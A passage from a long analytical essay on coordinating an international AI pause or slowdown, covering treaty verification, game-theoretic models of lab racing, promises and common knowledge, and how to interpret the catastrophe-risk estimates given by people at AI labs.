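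A complete shutdown would be easier to check, because inspectors would only have to confirm that the machines were off. But fewer governments would accept it, because it would deprive people of the AI they already use. Pacing would require less of governments, but inspectors would have to measure how fast a company was improving its models, which is harder than checking whether it was training any.

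The drafters would police research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and would check that permitted training used only approved methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Verification has probably become harder since the drafters published their proposal in November 2025. They wanted to halt AI development before anyone built a system that could substantially automate AI research, because such a system could discover better methods while running on legally permitted chips. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones, which the drafters warned would be more invasive. By September 2026, Amodei thought AI's help in building new AI was already the main reason progress had sped up. A treaty signed now would need stronger controls than the one they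 designed.

Outside the institute, specialists mostly recommend building better verification tools before relying on them. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification.

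Toda's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to Amodei, proposes a United Nations body with authority beyond any one coalition, which would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. More countries might trust such a body than would trust a council led by the United States and China. The draft treaty keeps its council small because fewer members can change the rules more quickly.

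Embedded evaluators provide some practical experience, but the companies they work at invited them and can limit what they see. A treaty needs inspectors who can find what a government is trying to hide.

### Whether it would last

Even a successful pause could end too soon. The drafters expect their pause to last as long as the danger does, potentially for decades. They think an agreement between only the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would hold only until the next closest country caught up, probably within a couple of years. Their coalition would therefore restrict chip exports, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt other countries' projects.

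Better training methods would also make the treaty's limits less effective over time. Suppose that training a dangerous AI with today's methods would take 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the treaty's limit. If that requirement keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a dangerous training run will fit within the limit after about 6.3 years. If the research ban halves the rate of improvement, this will take about 12.6 years. A single discovery could shorten either period. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved as much computing power as nearly two years of ordinary progress.

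Politics could end a pause sooner. A ten-year pause would have to survive at least two American presidential elections, and any new president could decide that China was cheating.

Supporters of a treaty often point to nuclear arms control as evidence that rivals can restrain themselves. The comparison is useful for verification because nuclear weapons and advanced AI both need scarce physical materials, and because Washington and Moscow learned to inspect each other's weapons while remaining enemies. Drawing on this experience, the drafters propose starting with small confidence-building measures and adding stricter ones later.

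But an expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties. Several differences between AI and nuclear weapons support this view. The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two thirds every year, unlike the amount of uranium a bomb needs. Chips also have millions of ordinary users, while warheads had almost no use outside government. And the Cold War treaties let both superpowers keep enough weapons to deter an attack, so moderate cheating would not have decided a war, but a country that secretly built a controllable superintelligence might win permanently.

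The history of nuclear testing is closer to what Lifland proposes. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. But in 1963 all three signed a treaty banning all tests except underground ones. So rivals can pause before they have a treaty, and negotiations can survive the collapse of a pause. However, the three countries already had nuclear weapons when they stopped testing, and a pause of less than three years would be much too short for Lifland.

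### The claim that divides the two camps

Amodei and Lifland disagree most about China. Neither treats antitrust law as a lasting obstacle, since both want the government involved. Both would give the US government the power to stop a dangerous training run. Amodei insists on verification, and the treaty Lifland recommends requires it. They also disagree about how long a pause would have to last, mainly because they disagree about how difficult alignment is.

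Amodei calls the chance of China joining very low. Lifland gives no figure, but he thinks the chance is high enough to justify pausing first. That difference alone could explain a large gap in their views of a pause. Ann, the invented safety researcher, gave a pause a 5 percent chance of succeeding, and Ben, the invented campaigner, gave it 25 percent. If both put the chance of everything else going right at 50 percent, Ann must put the chance of China joining at 10 percent and Ben at 50 percent.

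More precisely, the disagreement is about how China would respond to an American pause. Amodei's view that China will not join while American companies are racing is compatible with Lifland's view that it might join once they had stopped. China's dismissal of the September proposals is little evidence of how it would respond to a pause, because no American company had stopped.

The United States could learn something about the feasibility of a pause without pausing, by offering China the joint verification work that IFP recommends. If China refused even that, Amodei's pessimism would look much more justified. Acceptance would strengthen Lifland's case only a little, because helping to design inspections is a much smaller commitment than submitting to them.

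## How expectations about others can make a pause possible or impossible

China's response to an American pause would depend partly on what Chinese officials expected Washington to do next, and Washington's willingness to pause depends on how it expects China to respond. If each side expects the other to race, both may race even though both would rather pause.

### Two games

Suppose two labs must each choose whether to pause or race before seeing what the other does. Each lab's payoff reflects everything it cares about, including its profits and the risk of catastrophe.

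| | The other lab pauses | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | You get 4, they get 4 | You get 0, they get 3 |
| You race | You get 3, they get 0 | You get 2, they get 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Each lab does best by doing whatever the other does. If q is the chance that the other lab pauses, pausing has an expected value of 4q and racing has an expected value of 3q + 2(1 − q), so pausing is better when q is above two thirds. If a lab has no idea what its rival will do and so sets q at one half, racing is better.

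If the lone racer's payoff is 5 instead of 3, racing has an expected payoff of 5q + 2(1 − q), which is more than the 4q from pausing, however likely the other lab is to pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both labs race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 4 from pausing together.

In an assurance game, or stag hunt, the labs only need confidence in each other, because neither gains by breaking a pause that the other keeps. In a prisoner's dilemma, they also need something that makes cheating less attractive, such as a penalty. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt. It adds that rivals who meet repeatedly can punish cheating later, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. Repetition helps less if one lab could win the race permanently, because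 nobody could then punish it.

### How pessimism comes true

Two advisers to the same lab might agree about the risk of catastrophe and every payoff in the table but disagree about how likely the rival is to pause. If one puts the chance at 60 percent, pausing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so that adviser recommends racing. If the other puts it at 75 percent, pausing is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so that adviser recommends a pause.

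If both labs listen to advisers who say there is a 60 percent chance that the other will pause, both race, and each takes the other's racing as proof that the pessimists were right. Each lab would have paused if it had put the chance at 75 percent, so if both had done so, the optimists would have looked right. One lab can't fix this by becoming optimistic alone, because it would pause and get nothing while its pessimistic rival raced.

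Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar pattern in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. If this risk is low enough, the firms race. If it is high enough, constant racing is unstable, because a leader would gain by slowing briefly even if its rival never slowed. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

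In one of their examples from this middle range, racing together is worth about 0.345 for each unit of a firm's current profits, while pacing together from a level start is worth 0.4 by their formula. But a leader would get only 0.340 by slowing down while its rival races, so it keeps racing. The more a rival's progress cuts into a firm's profits, the wider the middle range is and the more expectations matter.

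A milder measure than a pause may need less trust. Suppose slowing down together is worth 3, slowing alone 1.5, racing alone 2.5 and racing together 2. Slowing is then better if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to slow too, so the adviser who said 60 percent would oppose a pause but support the milder measure. Amodei's case for an international speed limit has this form. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thinks going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer. A milder measure would need just as much trust as a pause if it shrank the gains and losses in equal proportion.

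### Which game the labs and states are in

A developer who thinks even the winner of the race might well die has the payoffs of an assurance game, while one who expects to win safely has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if it goes well and 0 if it ends in catastrophe, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| Risk of catastrophe from racing alone | Payoff from racing alone | Pause if the chance that the other lab pauses is above |
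|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | Never pause |
| 25% | 3.75 | 89% |
| 40% | 3 | 67% |
| 60% | 2 | 50% |

In this example, winning safely is worth a quarter more than pausing together, so the game changes at a risk of 20 percent. A lab head who puts the risk at 10 percent would race even if certain that the rival would pause. One who puts it at 25 percent would pause, but only if very confident that the rival would too. The payoffs are invented, and the first column gives the risk from racing alone, which may differ from a person's p(doom). Still, two people with estimates between 10 and 25 percent could be playing different games.

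*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma because superintelligence is so dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* ranks the outcomes for a state in the same order as the assurance game, from best to worst: nobody races, it races alone, everybody races, and it alone holds back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. But a government that expected to control its own superintelligence might rank racing alone first, and these arguments would not persuade it unless it changed its mind about the danger.

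It is hard to tell from public statements which game a leader is in. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A leader with assurance payoffs who doubted China would pause would say that, but so would one who intended to race whatever China did.

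Journalists usually describe the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but that a lab or country that slows down alone risks losing. The same is true in an assurance game. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether a lab would keep to a joint pause even if it could win by breaking it.

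### Offers to slow down if others do

The heads of two labs came close to offering a joint slowdown at Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society, but that it "would require some coordination". Amodei thought AI might surpass humans at everything within one or two years, and said he wished he had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected.

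The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told Amodei that he could just slow down. He replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it would be very hard to reach an enforceable agreement with them. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident that they could work that out. So Amodei trusted at least one rival lab enough to expect an agreement, and saw China as the obstacle.

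Asked on another panel whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, Hassabis said, "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. His answer doesn't settle which game he is in, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer pausing together to racing together.

A protest group called Stop the AI Race wanted lab leaders to turn such remarks into promises. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported that dozens of people demonstrated outside the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March. They marched again in July. They demanded that the head of every major lab publicly promise to pause frontier development if every other major lab credibly does the same (Sloan, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, 2026). Sloan would not have joined a march against AI in general, but admired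 the "elegance" of this demand.

A lab with assurance payoffs would lose nothing by making this promise, since it would never have to pause alone. A lab that expected to gain by racing while others paused would have a reason to refuse, at least if others could enforce the promise. A refusal could therefore be some evidence that a lab expected to gain this way, although it might also refuse because it disliked the wording or feared an antitrust suit.

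But even if every lab made the promise, they could all keep racing indefinitely without breaking it, each waiting for the others to pause. They would also need a date or an event that started the pause for everyone at once. Anthropic recognised this in June 2026, when it wrote, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

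### The July 2026 employee statement

The 1,171 lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wanted tools for a joint slowdown because, they wrote, every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms" and that he would like labs to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved.

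A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose two lab heads both want a joint pause, and each has heard privately that the other does. If neither knows that the other has heard, each may still expect the other to race as a precaution, and so may race too. If both state their support for a pause on the same public page, they no longer have that reason to race. Public statements can therefore make each side more confident that the other will pause, without changing anyone's view of AI.

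The statement also affected people inside the companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* defends the statement against the charge that open letters with vague commitments are worthless, partly because employees now all knew that their executives approved of supporting a slowdown. The executives' approval was fairly clear. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement, while Meta declined to comment.

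However, the signatories had made only a modest opinion common knowledge. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted how much they disagreed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive, while Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quoted figures showing that 546 of Anthropic's 5,567 employees (9.8 percent) had signed by the evening of 28 July. A rival could learn from these signatures that many people at Anthropic wanted the option of slowing down, but not whether Anthropic would pause if its rivals did.

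### More than two players

A pause among many labs needs more trust than a pause between two. In the assurance game, if a lab has one rival, a 90 percent chance that the rival will pause is more than enough. If it has four rivals, each 90 percent likely to pause, and any one of them could ruin the pause by racing, the chance that all four pause is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, which is just too low. With nine rivals, each would have to be almost 96 percent likely to pause.

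If the rivals' decisions weren't independent, the chance that all four pause could be close to 90 percent. A lab far behind the leaders might also race for a while without doing much damage.

Gaps in public support therefore matter. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, was the only company conspicuously missing from the July signatures. Musk closed much of that gap in September by endorsing Amodei's essay, but Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was changing their mind in a similar way.

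### Racing in secret

Labs can also pretend to pause. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in September that an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its newest public model, had proved a famous mathematical conjecture. Competitors who judged OpenAI by its public models would have underestimated it.

Fudenberg and Koh added hidden models to their game by assuming that rivals see a new model only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed delay. In the middle range of risk, where expectations decide the outcome, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. With a longer delay, a firm gains by cheating because it can build a large lead before its rival reacts. If the risk is high enough, firms can sustain pacing with any delay, because the danger outweighs the benefit of a lead.

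Detection can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose that a lab racing in secret gets 5 if nobody notices, but that the other lab resumes racing if it finds out, leaving both with 2. If the chance of detection is two thirds, cheating on a lab that pauses is worth 5 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 3 on average, less than the 4 from keeping the pause. The honest lab now gets an average of 1.33 instead of 0 when its rival cheats. With these payoffs, a lab should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 40 percent likely to pause. Inspectors can therefore miss some cheating and still make a pause worthwhile, provided they catch the rest early enough for the honest lab to recover.

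### Promises that cost nothing

Even in the assurance game, a lab that intends to race gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival pauses, so it has a reason to sound cooperative. On 12 September, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reported Altman's view that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside. Berkowitz suggested that endorsing safety might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms, which would give them a reason to endorse it even if they didn't intend to slow down.

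Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said that tech companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, Axios reported. A company could honestly want an international slowdown and still dislike a particular state bill, but rivals deciding whether to trust it would reasonably look at its lobbying as well as its public statements.

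Suppose a lab thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to keep a pause. If trustworthy and untrustworthy rivals are equally willing to endorse a slowdown, an endorsement leaves the figure at 60 percent. Keeping a small promise that requires some sacrifice is better evidence. If trustworthy rivals keep such promises 90 percent of the time and untrustworthy ones 50 percent, a kept promise raises the figure to 73 percent, which is enough to justify a pause in the assurance game. A broken promise lowers it from 60 to 23 percent.

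Altman's promise to admit embedded evaluators gave rivals a chance to test OpenAI in this way. OpenAI did admit them but gave them less access than he had promised, so its rivals could reasonably disagree about whether to trust it more or less.

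## What it means to act on a stated probability

Lab heads can put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent as easily as they can endorse a slowdown, so critics often doubt that people who keep building AI believe their own numbers. To judge whether they do, we need a way to tell what people believe without relying on what they say.

### Credence and stated estimates

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed one in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He measured the strength of a belief by what a person would do because of it. In his example, a traveller at a crossroads takes the road that is probably right, then sees someone far off across the fields who could confirm it. The distance the traveller would walk to ask shows how confident he is. Suppose that reaching the right place instead of the wrong one is worth 10 units to him, and that the longest detour he would make costs 2. The detour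 helps only if he is on the wrong road, so:

confidence = 1 − 2/10 = 80 percent

Credence is belief measured through choices under uncertainty. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey began treating credences as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility, which is the value of each outcome weighted by its probability, instead of as descriptions of a mental state. By that standard, critics who say a lab head doesn't believe in a 20 percent risk of catastrophe would have to show that no plausible set of other beliefs and values, combined with that number, could produce the lab head's conduct.

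How a person states an estimate can depend on the audience and the reason for sharing it. Hubinger publicly posted "more than 10 percent" in support of a colleague who had resigned. In a planning meeting, he might have given a range, a list of conditions or no number at all.

People also interpret the same probability differently. Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) thought an optimist's estimate would be about a thousand times lower. Speakers who know that interpretations differ may choose a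 number partly for its effect on listeners, without lying about how worried they are.

### Bets on the end of the world

The usual way to check a stated probability is to offer a bet. Ramsey thought this method sound but inexact, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person and some people like or dislike betting. The method fails for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect. A ticket that pays $1,000 if AI kills everyone is worthless even to somebody who is 99 percent sure it will.

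The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem by agreeing that the pessimist would be paid first, so he could spend the money before any catastrophe. Caplan paid Yudkowsky, the pessimist, $100 in January 2017. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI with goals of its own has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

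If Yudkowsky cared as much about a dollar in 2030 as about a dollar in 2017, he would gain from this bet only if he put the risk above 50 percent. But most people value later money less, even if they expect to be alive to spend it. The more they discount it, the lower the risk at which they would take the bet.

| Yearly discount on later money | Accept the bet if the risk by 2030 is above |
|---|---|
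| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% or more | 0% |

In the bottom row, the bet is attractive simply as a loan. We can therefore infer little about Yudkowsky's credence from his acceptance unless we know how he values money later compared with money now. The deadline limits the inference further, since he could be nearly certain of catastrophe but expect it after 2030.

Bets like this are even less informative about estimates between 10 and 25 percent. Someone who saw a 20 percent risk over the same thirteen years, and didn't otherwise discount later money, would repay at most $125 for $100 today, or about 1.7 percent interest a year. People's ordinary impatience can easily vary by that much, so it would be hard to tell from the bet whether someone's estimate was 20 percent or zero.

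In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan observes that Yudkowsky has "legions of disciples" but that nobody else tried to make the same bet until Greg Colbourn accepted one. The lack of other bettors is weak evidence that the rest are insincere. Many of them may expect a later catastrophe, and anyone who wants to spend money before the world ends can take out an ordinary loan instead.

The stock market is no better as a test. *Betting on AI risk* discusses why people who expect doom don't act on it in the market, and mentions the common answer that they did, by buying Nvidia shares. But those shares rise if AI becomes valuable, which optimists expect too. None of these bets could show what someone thinks a pause would achieve either, so Ann and Ben, who both say 20 percent, could accept identical terms and still choose opposite careers.

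### Sincere numbers that don't guide choices

People can sincerely state a probability and still not use it when they decide what to do. Sometimes the estimate is too vague to help them choose. Suppose a lab head thinks the risk is between 5 and 40 percent, says 20 when a journalist insists on one figure, and would build only if the risk were below 20. The range includes risks on both sides of that threshold, so it doesn't settle whether to build.

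*Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) describes when a range of probabilities is enough to act on. Someone who puts the chance of rain between 10 and 80 percent, and is wearing a $3,000 suede coat, should take an umbrella, because that is the better choice at every probability in the range. When different probabilities in the range would lead to different choices, the person has to choose one to act on. Lennertz thinks people may sometimes reasonably choose different numbers at different times, though not if they keep switching back and forth. A lab head could therefore say 20 percent and act on 10 without lying. The danger is that they will choose whichever number would justify the next launch.

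A single probability can also hide how little the speaker knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, divides an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. One expert might assign these 25, 75 and 0 percent, and another 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6 percent. Both could report a probability of 25 percent, since each has three times as much certainty against catastrophe as for it. But the second expert has much more to learn, and so has more reason to wait for better evidence before making an irreversible decision.

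Some people state the probability their own reasoning gives but act on one that also accounts for other people's views. Suppose a researcher's own arguments lead to 30 percent, but she gives equal weight to the superforecasters' median of about 0.4 percent, so she acts on roughly 15 percent. She has a good reason to tell colleagues 30 percent, because if everyone reported a figure already adjusted towards the group, the group would count the same opinions repeatedly. But a journalist who didn't know this would think she was acting on a probability about twice as high as the one she uses.

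A person can also accept the argument for a risk without feeling that it is real. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) writes that for years he took the danger seriously intellectually but still had a gut expectation that life would stay normal. He had published estimates of a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 percent chance that people would develop sufficiently advanced AI by then, which together implied a risk of about 8 percent if such AI arrived. When he imagined facing machines that could outthink people at science and strategy, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8 percent risk would warrant, and he concluded that 5 percent was too low.

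Carlsmith recommends that people who expect to become more worried about AI raise their estimates now. Someone who says 10 percent today, but is sure that seeing the next model would make them say 30, should already say 30. More generally, someone whose probabilities are consistent can't believe there is more than a 50 percent chance that their estimate will ever double. Carlsmith trusts his future self because he will have more evidence by then, but he makes an exception for known biases, such as a fear of flying that gets worse on the plane.

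Feelings can overstate or understate danger. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2008) discusses visitors who feel vertigo on a glass walkway they know is safe. With AI, people may feel safe while believing they are in danger. Carlsmith used to think such a mismatch was a strong reason to doubt the argument. He now gives it less weight, though he still thinks that people who don't feel or act as if they believe something "should stop and wonder".

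### Belief and acceptance

Habit and professional role can outweigh a probability that someone both believes and feels. Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means using it as a premise when deciding what to do. In L. J. Cohen's 1989 example, a lawyer accepts for professional purposes that her client is not guilty, although she doesn't believe it. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. Belief doesn't normally vary this way, because it depends on evidence, which is the same in court as at home.

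People at AI labs have good reasons to act on assumptions they don't fully believe. An engineer who schedules next year's model assumes that no catastrophe will happen before then. A safety researcher may assume that alignment is solvable, since otherwise no experiment would be worth planning. Both can make these assumptions and still estimate a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

An assumption that helps people do their work becomes a problem when they also use it to decide whether to do the work at all. A lawyer may assume in court that her client is not a thief, but she shouldn't rely on that when deciding whether to give him her house keys. A lab head may assume success while planning a training run, but has to drop the assumption when deciding whether to start it.

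In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter suggests that people accept something by stopping a contrary belief from having its usual effects on their thoughts and actions, much as they control an emotion. That takes deliberate effort, but someone who has trained models for ten years may, out of habit, never ask at work whether a 20 percent chance of catastrophe is too high, especially if their income depends on the answer. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving or seeing its shares lose value.

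### Whether the numbers are reliable enough to use

Some critics think governments shouldn't act on these numbers even if the people who give them are sincere. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument goes:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, so it can't rely on a probability that nobody can justify.
2. Forecasters can't estimate the risk from past cases, because nothing similar enough has happened.
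3. They can't calculate it from theory, as scientists partly can for asteroid impacts.
4. That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously.
5. Track records can't show whose judgement to trust.
6. The estimates are probably too high, partly because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it.

They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates, and should choose policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible.

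There is strong evidence that forecasters disagree about the risk. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI specialists still put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at most a hundredth of that.

The claim about track records is less convincing for estimates as high as 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never going below 1 percent, and calculate that under one common scoring rule it would take around a hundred million forecasts to expose the flaw. But the error would show much sooner if a forecaster regularly gave 20 percent to events with a 1 percent chance. In fifty such forecasts, they would expect about ten of the events to happen, and probably one or none would. The better objection to a 20 percent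 estimate is that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction.

The main reply to the argument is that governments have to choose some policy, and refusing to estimate the risk still implies a judgement about it. Suppose a restriction would halve the risk, and a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the restriction's costs. The restriction is then worthwhile if the risk is above 2 percent. A government that rejects it because nobody can estimate the risk acts as it would if it were confident the risk was below 2 percent.

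Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle of government, but someone who puts the risk at 20 percent could hold it too. Opponents of the labs can also use it to argue that companies that endanger everyone owe people a justification. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a judgement of their own when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commented on the essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and that governments should also check whether their policies would do good if the risk were high.

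Similar objections reappeared after Hubinger's post. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called such an estimate "a hunch with a percent sign", and Gold asked lab employees to explain the dangers without numbers. Leaving out the numbers would avoid false precision, but a lab would still have to decide whether the danger was too great to launch a model. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using the forecasts in public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies, so a lab head can't use their argument to justify ignoring his or her own estimate.

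### When building is consistent with the number

Continuing to build does not by itself show that someone is insincere about a 20 percent risk, because their choice also depends on how much they think each option would change it. Building to reduce the risk is consistent with the number if they also believe all of the following:

- The risk would be higher if they stopped, for example because less careful developers would take their place or because their own work makes AI safer.
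- They couldn't reduce the risk more by doing something else, such as campaigning for a pause.
- It is morally permissible to take part, even though most of the people at risk never agreed to it.

Someone could reject the first two beliefs and still build AI without contradicting themselves, if they thought that the benefits of their work justified the extra risk and that they were entitled to impose it on others. A person who holds none of these beliefs may be acting against their own judgement rather than lying, just as smokers who say that cigarettes kill usually believe it.

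Ramsey's traveller suggests a better test, which is how far people will go out of their way to reduce the risk. A precaution that removes a fixed share of the risk is worth more when the risk is higher, so somebody who really believes the risk is 20 percent should be willing to give up about 200 times as much for it as somebody who puts the risk at 0.1 percent. If a lab head agreed that a safety test would work but wouldn't delay a launch by a day to run it, that would be a much better reason to doubt their 20 percent estimate than the fact that they run a lab.

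## What words and conduct show about the estimates people give

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave up his shares over the danger of AI. He explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

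In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". If anything, he wrote, many executives and senior researchers phrase things "to sound sensible" in the press, though he hears the same people express fear. He gave no probability of his own.

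Hubinger replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was right, and added his own estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade. Marks wrote that AI could cause human extinction in the next few years and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said that her peers commonly felt this way. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know what probability he would give for literal extinction, but called the current pace "frankly terrifying". On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

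Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger stayed. Their jobs may explain part of the difference. Coxon's work made models more capable, so his leaving slowed Anthropic down slightly, if at all. Hubinger's work is meant to make models safer, and Anthropic would have lost some of that work if he had left. They also judged the company differently. Hubinger wrote that it was trying its best, while Coxon thought neither lab was acting responsibly and that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

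### Three readings of a public estimate

A public estimate of the risk may be sincere. It may also be exaggerated to sell products, attract investment or shape regulation, or understated by someone who wants to sound reasonable. People would talk and behave differently in each case.

| If public estimates are | Private talk should be | Over time, statements should | Costly precautions should be |
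|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | About as worried | Change with the evidence | In proportion to the estimate |
| Exaggerated | Less worried | Grow more alarming when there is something to sell or a law to shape | Rare, or secretly profitable |
| Understated | More worried | Become blunter when people leave or when blunt talk becomes normal | Larger than the estimate would justify |

Different readings may fit different people, or the same person in front of different audiences. On television, a chief executive could sound calmer than he feels, and in a meeting with regulators he could sound more alarmed than he feels. All three readings concern only whether an estimate is honest, and an honest estimate can still be badly wrong.

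### What people say in private

Coxon's account supports the understatement reading, since he says he hears more fear in private than executives show in public. But he told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). The political scientist Ian Bremmer, who thought Coxon had been there six weeks, was surprised that he could reach such a definite conclusion so quickly. Sceptics also noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared. He had evidently planned the announcement with journalists, but people who resign on principle often do that.

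People still employed at the labs who agreed with Coxon are more persuasive than Coxon, because they had more to lose. However, they were not independent witnesses. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Once Hubinger had agreed in public, others could do so more safely, and colleagues who thought Coxon was wrong had little reason to comment.

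On 24 November Axios published a broader account of what staff were saying privately, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources described debates inside the two companies and said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

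The companies sounded much calmer. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither repeated the view that training should stop.

This gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that the labs invented the fear. A leak about very powerful secret models could help a company's share price, and Anthropic had listed its shares five days earlier. But the sources also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which no company would want to publicize.

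The Axios report conflicts with Marks's claim about seniority. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Both accounts could be true if Marks was thinking of senior researchers and the employees were thinking of managers. People who talk to reporters may also be unusually unhappy with their bosses. An anonymous survey of staff, broken down by rank, would show who is right.

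We can't tell from this how much larger the private estimates are. Coxon and Mills's sources described fear without giving percentages, so a lab head who says 20 percent in public might privately believe 25 or 60. Some public wording may have been chosen to soften the message. Amodei's "really, really badly" is easier to say on a stage than "everyone dies", but someone with no exact outcome in mind would also say it.

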